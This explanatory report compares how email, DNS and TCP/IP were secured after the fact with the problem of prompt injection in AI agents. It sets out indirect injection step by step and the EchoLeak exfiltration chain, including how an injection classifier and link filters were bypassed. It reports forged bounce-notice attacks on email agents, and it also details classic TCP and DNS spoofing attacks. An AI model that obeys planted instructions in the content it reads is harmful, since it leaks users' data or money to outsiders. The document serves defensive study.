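# Adding security to systems built for trusted users: lessons from email, DNS and TCP/IP for prompt injection

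## How the early Internet and chat models came to trust their inputs

The Internet runs on protocols, which are agreed rules for exchanging messages between computers. TCP/IP governs how data travels between machines, the Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) moves email. Engineers wrote the basic versions between the early 1970s and 1983, mostly for research sites whose staff knew one another, and none of these protocols required a computer to prove its identity. Strangers joined the network later, and for some forty years other engineers have been adding protections to systems already in use, with mixed results.

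Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have gone through the same change much faster. Companies released them to converse with a cooperative user and soon connected them to web pages and mailboxes that strangers can write to. That exposed them to prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act against the wishes of its user or developer.

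### Packets, names and mail

Data crosses the Internet in packets. Clark (2017), in *Designs for an Internet*, describes a packet as an independent unit of data that begins with a header containing its delivery instructions. The header includes the address of the computer the packet is going to and the address of the computer that sent it. Routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, read the destination address and make a "best effort" to deliver the packet, with no promise about speed or loss. Basic delivery doesn't use the source address, so the sending computer can put anything there. Using a false source address is the simplest case of spoofing, which means making a message appear to come from someone else.

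The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) builds a reliable stream from these packets by numbering the bytes, so that the two ends can put them in order and resend any that go missing. To open a connection, computer A sends computer B a packet with a starting number. B acknowledges it and sends its own starting number. Once A acknowledges B's number, the two can exchange data.

B sends its reply to the source address in the first packet, so an attacker who forged that address never sees B's number and must guess it to complete the opening. Such an attacker is called off-path, meaning they can send forged messages but cannot read the traffic between the two victims. The numbers hinder an off-path attacker, but they were meant for bookkeeping, and in the 1980s they were easy to predict. Many machines of the time also let in anyone who appeared to connect from a listed address, with no password.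 Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, recount how Steven Bellovin put these two facts together at the end of that decade and concluded that an attacker could impersonate a trusted host (a computer attached to the network) and run commands on a remote system without authentication (a check on who had sent the message).

To find the address for a domain name, a computer queries a DNS resolver, usually run by the user's Internet provider or employer. The resolver sends the question to the name server responsible for that name, in a single packet marked with an identifying number. In the original design, the resolver accepts the first reply that matches the question and the number and appears to come from that server's address. Nothing in the reply proves that the server sent it. The resolver then stores the answer and gives it to everyone else who looks up that name,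 for as long as the reply specifies, so one forged packet can misdirect many people for hours.

In an SMTP exchange, the sending machine connects to the receiving one, identifies itself, specifies a sender and one or more recipients, and transmits the message. The message has its own "From" line, which the reader sees, and the protocol does not require it to match the specified sender. The original rules did not require either to be checked. Anyone who could reach a mail server could therefore forge the sender of a message, and students sent letters that appeared to come from the president of their university.

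### A network of colleagues

These choices made sense given who was connected. The ARPANET, the research network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started in 1969, had four nodes at the end of that year, 15 in 1971 and 37 in 1973, according to Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019). Few institutions could qualify to join. David Walden, who worked on the network's packet switches at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, told Xconomy that if someone at a site had misbehaved, "that would have been pointed out and somebody would have been fired." The threat of being fired provided some security as long as every user worked for an approved institution.

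The early network already had security holes by December 1973, when Bob Metcalfe, then at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, circulated a one-page memo titled *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973). It was part of the Request for Comments (RFC) series, the informal notes that later became the Internet's standards documents. Metcalfe complained that sites used to guarding a locked computer room had not adjusted to remote users, and that people still chose passwords such as their initials or the host's name spelled backwards. Callers could use the dial-in machines without identifying themselves, and the phone numbers circulated freely. He reported that in recent weeks at least two major hosts had crashed under suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the administrator's password on a third system.

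Two years later Jon Postel, an editor of the RFC series, described a different problem in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975). A host could not refuse messages selectively. It had to read everything addressed to it to receive the messages it wanted, so a single malfunctioning machine could use up the host's processor time and clog the network for everyone else. Postel suggested that a host should be able to tell its packet switch to discard messages from a named source, either at the receiving end or, better for the network, at the sender's own switch. He used "junk mail" to mean messages from machines that were broken or "simply annoying", not advertising.

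His remedy also relied on the ARPANET's design. The switch, not the host, supplied the source of each message, so a block list would have worked. Under the later Internet Protocol, the sending host writes its own source address and can evade a block list by writing a different one.

What the designers were trying to achieve instead is on record. David Clark, who helped lead the protocol work in the 1980s, set down the priorities in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The overriding aim was to connect networks that already existed. Below it came seven further goals, in order of importance:

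1. communication continues when networks or gateways (now called routers) fail;
2. the Internet supports several types of service;
3. it accommodates many kinds of network;
4. different organisations can manage their own parts;
5. it is cost effective;
6. attaching a host takes little effort;
7. the use of resources is accountable.

Clark stressed at the time that a different order of goals would have produced a different network. When he annotated the paper in 2013, he noticed that the list does not contain the word "security", and he found this hard to explain. Nothing in the text under the first goal suggests that someone might cause the failures deliberately, though the goal itself sounds like security. "Accountable", in the last goal, meant keeping track of who had used how much. When Clark drew up a comparable list around 2008, he put security first.

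The first goal, surviving failures, also affected the last. The designers kept all knowledge of an ongoing conversation in the two computers holding it and none in the gateways between them. Clark called this fate-sharing, because the record of a conversation is lost only if one of those computers is lost. This left nothing in the middle of the network that could detect whether a host was misbehaving. Clark wrote in 2013 that the architecture has to trust the hosts and has no approach to those that misbehave. The designers saw this problem in 1988 but did not know how to think about it.

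In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and, according to Bucknall and colleagues, disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. It could spread without forging an address. It guessed passwords, including the account name spelled backwards, fifteen years after Metcalfe's memo. It also followed the lists of trusted machines that administrators had set up for convenience. Finally, it used a debugging feature of a common mail program that accepted a command in place of a recipient's name, so the receiving computer executed part of the mail it had been sent. Of these three methods, the last is the most similar to prompt injection in language models.

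### Overlooked, or considered and blocked?

Security had at least been discussed in the Internet's early years, although the usual story is that nobody thought about it. Clark's puzzlement supports that story, and so does a passage from the period, quoted by Bucknall and colleagues, which says that a community of scholars should not have to build high walls and that its members would climb them anyway. But the passage argues against walls, so someone had raised the idea.

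Several people warned early about network security. The journalist Fred Kaplan, interviewed in The Long + Short's *Going dark* (2016), describes a 1967 paper by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, which warned that a network with access from many unsecured places could not keep secrets. When Kaplan asked the former ARPA director about the paper, the director said his team had begged not to be given a security requirement. He compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane must carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. Kaplan was repeating the director's recollection several decades after the events, and the story was probably embellished over time.

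Peter Denning recalls that at a meeting in Colorado in January 1972, he and others wanted the network to identify who was behind an incoming request, a sort of caller ID. He told Xconomy that most of the room opposed the idea because they believed people had a right to be anonymous.

The word "blocked" better fits encryption, which has a separate history. Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, said in a 2009 Scientific American interview, *Vint Cerf*, that the only cryptography within reach in 1973 was classified. He was working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secured version of the Internet at the time and could not tell his colleagues. (Another Scientific American interview, *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, dates the start of the NSA work to 1975.) The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that design work on an encryption system for defence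 and intelligence users began in 1973 and that the system was running by 1976. The Private Line Interface, a device of that period, sat between a host and its network switch and encrypted the traffic passing through it, according to Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2*, which introduces a history of the device by Fidler and Quinn DuPont. In 1983 the military, uneasy at how large the network had grown, took its own nodes off the ARPANET.

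Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though. An open paper introduced the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and a working method followed in 1977. Each party publishes one key and keeps another private, so strangers can check each other's messages without first sharing a secret. DARPA (formerly ARPA) dates the first implementation of TCP/IP to 1975, but the standard came out only in 1981 and the network switched over in 1983, so there was time to add the new cryptography. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf says that he had worked on the project for five years and wanted to see it run, and that stopping to add the cryptography would have slowed him down. He also doubts that it would have helped, because the student users would have lost their keys and perhaps given up on the network. He had sounded less sure in 2016, when he told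 Computerworld that he would probably try to include it if he had another chance.

Most of the conflict between the witnesses' accounts arises because they have different protections in mind. Encryption against outsiders existed, but secrecy rules and then impatience kept it out of the public design. An open meeting considered identifying the sender and decided against it. Clark says the designers had no ideas at all for dealing with a legitimate member of the network whose machine turns hostile. Neither of the other two measures would have solved that problem, since an encrypted network would still carry a compromised colleague's messages.

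### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units of a word or less, each represented by a number. Its only input is a single sequence of tokens, called the context window. The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

A chat product uses this process by arranging the text in a conventional order. The developer's standing instructions (the system text) come first, then what the user typed, then the model's earlier answers, with special marker tokens showing where each part begins. When someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the program fetches the messages, which the model cannot do by itself, and places their text in the same sequence after a marker for tool output. The user's eight-word request may then be followed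 by four thousand words from people the user has never met.

The model processes the markers as tokens like any others. Developers train it to give system text more weight than user text and to treat tool output as material to work on. The model tends to follow this training, but no other component enforces it. No step in the computation sets the four thousand words aside as data that cannot influence what the model does next, and the model could not summarize them if they had no influence.

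Prompt injection differs from packet forgery in a way that affects nearly every repair. A forged packet works because its source field is false. A chat program can fairly easily stop outsiders from forging the markers that label text by source, by converting any marker in a web page or email into ordinary characters. The text is then correctly labelled as tool output from the mailbox, for example, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. A correct label authenticates the sender, but the sequence of tokens has no field for authorisation, which determines what that sender is allowed to make happen.

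While chat models only chatted, the arrangement was tolerable for much the same reason as on the ARPANET. The person typing was usually also the person reading the answer, so a user who got the model to produce nonsense usually affected only themselves. The trust was never complete, since users did coax models into revealing their system text or writing what the developer had forbidden, and developers objected. But the exchange involved only two parties, both willing, and the output was text that did nothing until a person acted on it.

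Both conditions soon stopped holding. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 Microsoft had a chat model in its Bing search engine that read web pages to answer questions. Developers then gave models tools by describing a set of functions to them, such as one that sends an email. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. A model that can call tools and act over many steps is an agent. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it may be able to steer what it does. When that text is in retrieved material, such as a web page or an email, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Connections to tools have since multiplied, largely through shared formats such as the Model Context Protocol, for which Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 170,000 tools.

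### Repairing a system in use

A retrofit is a protection added to a system already in wide use. The system must keep working with parts that lack the protection, and this requirement causes most of the trouble.

On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET's managers permanently disabled the old host protocol, cutting off anyone who had not moved to TCP/IP. They could do this because one agency paid for the network and could set a deadline. Nobody has been in that position since. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes most Internet standards, cannot make anyone adopt them.

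A later protection therefore has to be backward compatible. A mail server that started refusing every message without proof of origin would at first refuse nearly all mail, so it has to accept unproven messages too, and an attacker can send one of those. Bucknall and colleagues point out that old versions kept for compatibility can create new ways to attack a system. The result is partial deployment, in which only some participants use a protection, and this state is often permanent. Partial deployment also weakens the incentive to join, because a measure that works only when both ends have it gives the first adopter very little safety in return for the work of deploying it.

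Security "is retrofittable into the internet", Cerf told the South China Morning Post, giving the example of HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. Bucknall and colleagues use the same example to make nearly the opposite point. The pieces of HTTPS were in place by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Both are right about HTTPS, since it was added successfully, but only after the web had run mostly unencrypted for two decades.

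Language models fit the definition only in part. A company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it for every customer overnight, which is closer to the ARPANET of 1983 than to today's Internet, though copies of openly released models stay wherever people have downloaded them. Bucknall and colleagues add that with frequent updates the weaknesses shift within months, but the defences might too. Agents, however, read the existing web and existing mail, written by people who have no reason to mark up their text for a model's benefit, and an agent limited to marked-up text would have almost nothing to read.

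The Internet's engineers tried many kinds of repair under these constraints. They made the values needed to forge a message harder to guess, filtered content, had senders prove their identity, moved commands out of the channel that carries content, and in some cases left the old part insecure and put protection around it. Some of these repairs worked well, some worked only once a few large companies insisted on them, and some have stalled for twenty years. Applying these lessons to language models requires knowing which repairs worked, and whether they worked for reasons that still hold when the receiver is a model reading prose rather than a program checking a field.

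## How prompt injection works once a model browses and acts

Prompt injection got its name before language models had many tools for taking actions. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate text into French. The text contained an order to ignore the directions above it and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's directions warned that the text might contain tricks. The programmer Simon Willison wrote up the examples a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), and Hackaday (2022) credited him with the term the same week.

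Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and poorly written software runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

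In Goodside's examples, he typed the attack text into the prompt himself. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the chatbot. Hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its developer's rules (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

### From planted text to harmful action

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) represents the material from which an email agent chooses its next action as *C* = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*, *Ω*⟩. *P* is the developer's system text, *I* the user's request, *M* the mail retrieved so far and *Ω* the set of tools the agent can call. An outsider who knows only the victim's email address cannot change *P*, *I* or *Ω*, but can add to *M* and so influence the action, which depends on all four.

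An indirect injection then runs as follows:

1. The attacker puts text where an agent may later fetch it, such as an email, a comment under an article, or a part of a web page that browsers do not display.
2. The user asks for something ordinary, like a summary of the week's mail, and the agent's software retrieves the attacker's text along with everything else that matches.
3. The software adds the text to the context window, correctly marked as tool output.
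4. The model computes its output from the whole sequence. If the attack works, it treats the planted text as a request and produces a tool call that the attacker wanted, for instance a search for invoices.
5. The software executes the call with the user's permissions, and the result can feed a further call that sends the invoices away.

For most of the attack, the attacker can send messages in but cannot read what passes between the user and the agent, like an off-path attacker on a TCP connection. An attacker who wants to steal information therefore needs a way to get it out, and in the best-documented case this took more ingenuity than getting the instruction in.

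### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail and files they are allowed to read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain those files through Copilot by sending a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it step by step.

A Microsoft classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts. The researchers got past it by phrasing their email as a business request to the human recipient, with no mention of an AI system. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, the retrieval software placed the email in the context window beside confidential documents.

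Copilot had no tool for sending mail, so the researchers used its answer to get the data out. The planted text led Copilot to include a link to the researchers' server, with the confidential data written into the web address. Loading such a link sends the data to the server, because a browser has to transmit the address to request the page.

Several protections should have stopped this. Copilot's software stripped external links from answers, but the filter recognised only one of the two usual ways of writing a link. A link also needs someone to click on it, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from an approved list of domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that generates previews by fetching whatever address it receives. This service passed the request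 on to the researchers' server. The researchers had also written in the email that Copilot should not mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

This is why the researchers describe the attack as "zero-click", although the employee still has to use Copilot for something. They reported it privately, and Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The details came out on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so when Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean that the theft was demonstrated on a real product.

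### The confused deputy

Copilot acted as a confused deputy, a program that holds some authority and is tricked into using it for someone else. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code for a computer to run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. A user named that file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write.

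EchoLeak involved two deputies, the Teams service and Copilot. The Teams service was on the browser's approved list and used that access on behalf of an unknown server. This flaw and its remedy are conventional, since engineers can restrict which addresses the service fetches. Copilot had the employee's right to read internal files and used it on behalf of an email's sender.

Copilot's case is harder to fix than the compiler's. Hardy's solution was to attach the requester's own permissions to each request, so that supplying a file's name would never give users access to a file they could not otherwise open. This works when the program can tell whose request it is serving. In EchoLeak, the employee had asked a question and was entitled to read the files Copilot consulted. The outsider's text, which was in the same token sequence as the employee's question, determined only what those files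 were used for, and file permission checks do not cover that.

### Attacks on working email agents

EchoLeak was a flaw in one product, but Wu and colleagues tested email agents as a class. Their method relies on bounce messages, which are much older than language models. When a delivery fails, the mail system reports it by sending another email, so a program reading the mailbox finds these notices among the ordinary messages. The wording of a notice doesn't prove that a mail server wrote it.

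The researchers' emails imitate such technical notices. They report a problem, such as a full mailbox or a message stuck in a queue, and then give a maintenance procedure that includes the harmful action. An agent that accepts the notice deletes or forwards mail because that seems necessary to continue the user's task.

For the controlled part of the study, the researchers built agents with four software frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attempted four attacks: stealing private mail, sending phishing messages to the victim's contacts, showing the user a false answer, and filling or emptying mail folders. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model and attack, 480 in all, and counted an attack as successful only when they observed its effect, such as the stolen email arriving.

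The attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials, or 73.5%, with rates ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Under the same conditions, four standard templates, which are more or less orders to do something else, succeeded in only 4.6% to 8.1% of trials. The best of the nine rival methods, which automatically refines its wording against a practice target, reached 33.1%. Removing only the forged notice, which made a false claim about the mailbox, cut the attack's success rate to 23.1%. Removing only the maintenance procedure cut it to 40.4%, so the false claim contributed more to the attack's success.

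The 127 failures are only partly reassuring. In 64 of them the model doubted or ignored the notice, rejected the proposed remedy, or refused outright, but most of the others failed because the agent completed only part of the job, called the wrong tool, lacked a permission or crashed. In twelve cases it stopped to ask for confirmation or further authorisation.

The second part of the study used 63 existing email applications, which the researchers found through GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. They ran every application with all six models on Gmail, and then with GPT-5.2 on up to ten mail services. All 870 combinations eventually gave way, after an average of fewer than two emails. (The 63 combinations of Gmail and GPT-5.2 appear to be in both sets, which would leave 807 distinct ones.)

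Here "eventually" means that the researchers repeated the attack until it worked and counted the attempts, so the result is not a 100% success rate per email. Given where the sample came from, the result may also not apply to the assistants that large mail providers build into their own products. Still, a real attacker can send a second email as easily as the researchers could, and 57 of the 63 applications carry out sensitive operations without asking the user.

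Wu and colleagues also built a defence that looks up the claimed condition through the mail provider's authenticated interface and checks that the proposed action fits the user's task. None of the 480 trials succeeded against it. They designed the defence for their own attack, though, and an email that makes no claim about the mailbox would face only the second check. They notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the problem. The disclosures led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but those flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published.

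### What has turned up in real use

Researchers carried out most of the published attacks on agents. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. The targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Several groups have now tried to find out what people other than researchers are doing, which takes a different kind of study.

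Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches to weed out tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which is about eight pages per million. Two search engines for Internet-connected machines supplied another 3,300 or so. The researchers then sorted the combined set by apparent aim, sometimes assigning more than one:

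| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Few of these injections look criminal. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had placed four fifths of the injections on their own sites, and the usual targets were scrapers, which collect web content in bulk. Much of what the researchers class as offensive is probably meant to sabotage unwelcome scrapers. About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor.

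They were also weak. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats, 5,200 runs in all, and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page arrived as plain text, and in about 1% or less when it kept its markup, though some of those runs failed only because the page was too long for the model. In six runs a model flagged the injection but still followed it. Summarizing a page is a much less risky task than running a mailbox, but these rates are not far from those of the crude templates in the email study.

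A search for known phrases mostly finds crude attacks. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email and the forged mailbox notices, because both were written to avoid the usual wording and because Common Crawl contains no private mail. The count is therefore a lower bound for one kind of injection.

Google searched the same archive for its April 2026 report, using pattern matching, then classification by its Gemini model, then human review. Its analysts found pranks, attempts to win favourable treatment from AI search, and pages meant to trap or deter AI readers. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, most of which appeared to be individuals experimenting. Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the report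 gives no totals, so it is unclear how many pages the rise represents.

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. The companies, all real businesses, had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The text arrives as the user's own words and not as retrieved material, so this isn't strictly indirect injection. That misleading label makes it the closest example in this section to ordinary spoofing. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded.

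*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two criminal campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library. The page contained hidden instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. These payments took place in a sandbox, so they do not show how much money, if any, real users lost.

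Another security company, Proofpoint, found sellers on underground forums offering kits for indirect injection at $150 a month. Proofpoint interprets the activity as preparation for attacks, Cybersecurity Dive reports (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The advertisements are evidence that the sellers expect customers, but not that the kits work.

### Does this look like early spam?

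Prompt injection is far rarer on the web than spam became in email. By the mid-2000s most email was spam, while the rate here is eight pages in a million. Spam's early years are a fairer comparison, and the people involved seem similar. A well-known early example of spam was an advertisement that Digital Equipment Corporation, a respectable computer maker, sent to several hundred ARPANET users in 1978. The companies that Microsoft caught were also legitimate businesses seeking free publicity, and they could use ready-made code sold as a "growth hack".

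It is hard to tell whether the growth is similar. Google's figure of 32% growth in three months would roughly triple the total in a year if it continued, but it comes from comparing just two dates. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of their pages and found that about two thirds of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. This shows that injections persist, but it can't be used to measure growth because the sample excluded pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

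The economics of prompt injection also differ from those of spam. A spammer could reach anyone with a mailbox and needed only a few buyers among a great many recipients. An injection planted in a web page earns the attacker nothing until an agent with access to money or private data happens to read it. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become able to do more and attackers use AI to cut their costs. About a quarter of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed had no counterpart in spam, because they were attempts to stop AI systems from reusing what was on the page.

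## Making forged messages hard to guess

Engineers protected TCP and DNS against off-path attackers by making the receiving software reject any message without a number that only someone who had seen the previous message would know. Both protocols already included suitable numbers for bookkeeping, so the main change was to make them unpredictable.

### Sequence numbers in TCP

Robert Morris described the attack on predictable starting sequence numbers in 1985, and Bellovin published an account of it in 1989. *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks* (Bellovin, 1996) explains it in detail. The attack can be used, for example, against a server B that runs commands from computer A without asking for a password.

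1. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to B, for instance to its mail service, and notes the starting number that B sends.
2. The attacker silences A by filling its queue of half-open connections with requests that seem to come from a machine that doesn't exist.
3. The attacker sends B an opening packet with A's address as the source. B's reply, with a new starting number, goes to A, which discards it.
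4. The attacker acknowledges the number that B must have sent, and B opens the connection.
5. The attacker sends a command, and B runs it as if it came from A.

Without step 2, A would answer B's unexpected reply with a reset packet, which closes the connection. Step 4 was easier because systems based on Berkeley Unix didn't follow the TCP specification, which called for a 32-bit counter that goes up by one about every four microseconds. They instead raised the counter by one fixed amount each second and another for each new connection, so an attacker could predict the next number from the one obtained in step 1.

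On Christmas Day 1994, an intruder used this method against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher in San Diego. Shimomura posted the technical details online a few weeks later. Most accounts attribute the attack to Kevin Mitnick, a hacker then on the run from the FBI.

The obvious repair is to pick every starting number at random. Bellovin had suggested that in 1989, but by 1996 he thought it would not work well, because the steadily rising counter also helps a computer to recognise delayed packets from an earlier connection between the same two programs. His memo, RFC 1948, keeps the counter and adds a secret offset:

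ISN = *M* + *F*(local address, local port, remote address, remote port, secret)

ISN is the initial sequence number and *M* is the four-microsecond counter. A port is a number that identifies a program on a computer. *F* is a cryptographic hash, a function whose result nobody can predict without knowing all the inputs. For any one pair of programs, the numbers still rise steadily. But the attacker connects to B from a different address, so *F* gives a different offset. The number B sends the attacker therefore no longer helps to predict the number B will send to A. A blind guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries.

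*Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (Gont and Bellovin, 2012) turned the memo into a proposed standard, 27 years after Morris's report, and the current TCP specification now includes it. Both versions describe good sequence numbers as "a palliative measure" at best and cryptographic authentication as the proper solution, since an eavesdropper can read the number.

Guessing is also easier when a connection is already open. A forged reset packet could work if its sequence number fell anywhere in the receive window, the range of bytes the computer is ready to accept. With a window of 65,536 bytes, an attacker needed at most 65,536 guesses instead of 4.3 billion. Touch (2007) warned in *Defending TCP Against Spoofing Attacks* that windows had grown large enough for attackers to find a valid number by brute force, and that the danger rises with the square of the connection's bandwidth.

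Attackers also found a way to exploit step 2. A server reserves memory for each half-open connection, and a flood of opening packets (called SYN packets) from forged addresses can use it all up. SYN cookies, which Dan Bernstein proposed in 1996, let the server avoid reserving this memory. The server calculates its starting number from the addresses, the ports, a slow clock and a secret, and keeps no record of the request. When an acknowledgement arrives, it repeats the calculation and opens the connection only if the numbers match. The server may lose some optional settings that the client offered in its first packet, but the client needs no new software.

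### Kaminsky's attack on DNS

DNS relied on a much smaller number, the transaction ID in a resolver's question, which has 16 bits and 65,536 possible values. In 2008 most resolvers also sent all their questions from a single port, which an attacker could find out, so the attacker had little left to guess besides the ID.

If 100 forged replies, each with a different ID, reach the resolver before the real one, the chance that one of them has the right ID is 100 in 65,536, or about 1 in 655. The resolver picks a new ID for every question, so the attacker needs about 655 such attempts on average and has an even chance of succeeding within 454.

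Engineers had thought that attackers would get few chances to race a forged reply against the real one, because when the real reply won, the resolver stored it and did not ask again until it expired. Hubert and van Mook (2009) calculated in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* that, if an answer stays valid for an hour, an attacker sending 7,000 forged replies a second would have a 10% chance of success within a day and 50% after a week.

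In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. His attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.org and then 2.example.org. The resolver has no stored answer for any of them, so every question starts a new race. The forged reply includes an extra record that gives a false name server for the domain, and if the resolver accepts it, later questions about the real names go to the attacker's machine. Hubert and van Mook put the time to an even chance at seven seconds. (That figure matches their formula for a domain with one name server. With 2.5, the average they cite, it would be about sixteen.)

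The fix was to send each question from a randomly chosen port. A reply has to arrive at the port the question came from, so the port became a second number an attacker had to guess, with about 64,000 usable values.

| | Transaction ID only | ID and random port |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 65,536 | about 4.2 billion |
| Chance that 100 forged replies include a match | 1 in 655 | 1 in 42 million |
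| Average number of races before success | 655 | 42 million |
| Average time at ten races a second | about a minute | about 49 days |

At the higher rate that Hubert and van Mook assumed, seven seconds becomes 116 hours, or just under five days. A patient attacker might accept the wait, but the operator has that long to notice a steady stream of unexpected packets.

Port randomisation existed before 2008, and Hubert and van Mook credit Bernstein, the inventor of SYN cookies, with the first DNS software to use it. In 2008, competing vendors released the change together for the first time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles the disclosure of software flaws, started notifying them on 21 April, and the announcement followed on 8 July. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) states that random ports would make attacks impractical, but that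 preventing them completely would require changes to the protocol such as DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic signatures to DNS records. CERT/CC also warned that a router or firewall between the resolver and the Internet could rewrite the ports and undo the benefit.

### How attackers won back part of the advantage

An attacker faces 65,536 × 64,000 combinations only if they must guess the ID and the port together. *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* (Man, Qian and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attack known as SAD DNS can find the port first and then the ID, which takes at most 65,536 + 65,536 guesses.

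The attack uses the error message that a computer returns when a packet arrives at a closed port. To save resources, Linux sends at most 1,000 of these messages a second, in bursts of up to 50. The attacker sends a resolver 50 packets with forged source addresses, each to a different port, and then one packet from their own address to a port they know is closed. If all 50 ports are closed, the error messages use up the limit and the last packet gets no answer. If the attacker does get an error back, at least one of the 50 ports is open, and they can narrow down which.

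The scan takes longer than an ordinary race allows, so the researchers also flooded the real name server with queries until its own rate limit kept it from answering most of them. With permission, they tried the attack on a working resolver that handles 70 million queries a day. All 20 daytime trials succeeded, after 504 seconds on average. They found over a third of open resolvers vulnerable. Linux developers responded by making the limit on error messages unpredictable, according to ISC's *SAD DNS*. (ISC, the Internet Systems Consortium, maintains BIND, the most widely used open-source resolver.)

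*DNS Cache Poisoning Like it’s 2006* describes a worse flaw in BIND, which Ben-Simhon and Klein reported to ISC in August 2025. BIND took both its ports and its IDs from the same fast random-number generator, which has a 128-bit internal state. Each state is a linear function of the one before, so anyone who learns enough of the output can recover the state by solving a set of linear equations. BIND also used this generator to shuffle the records in its answers, which an attacker could request. The order of a list of 23 or more records reveals one complete 32-bit output, so five lists give 160 equations for the 128 unknown bits of the state.

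After that, the attacker can calculate the next port and ID instead of guessing them. In the baseline tests, 92% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the version and method, and most successful attacks needed only a few forged packets. ISC switched to a cryptographically secure generator in October 2025. At the time, it knew of no attackers using the flaw, according to ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025).

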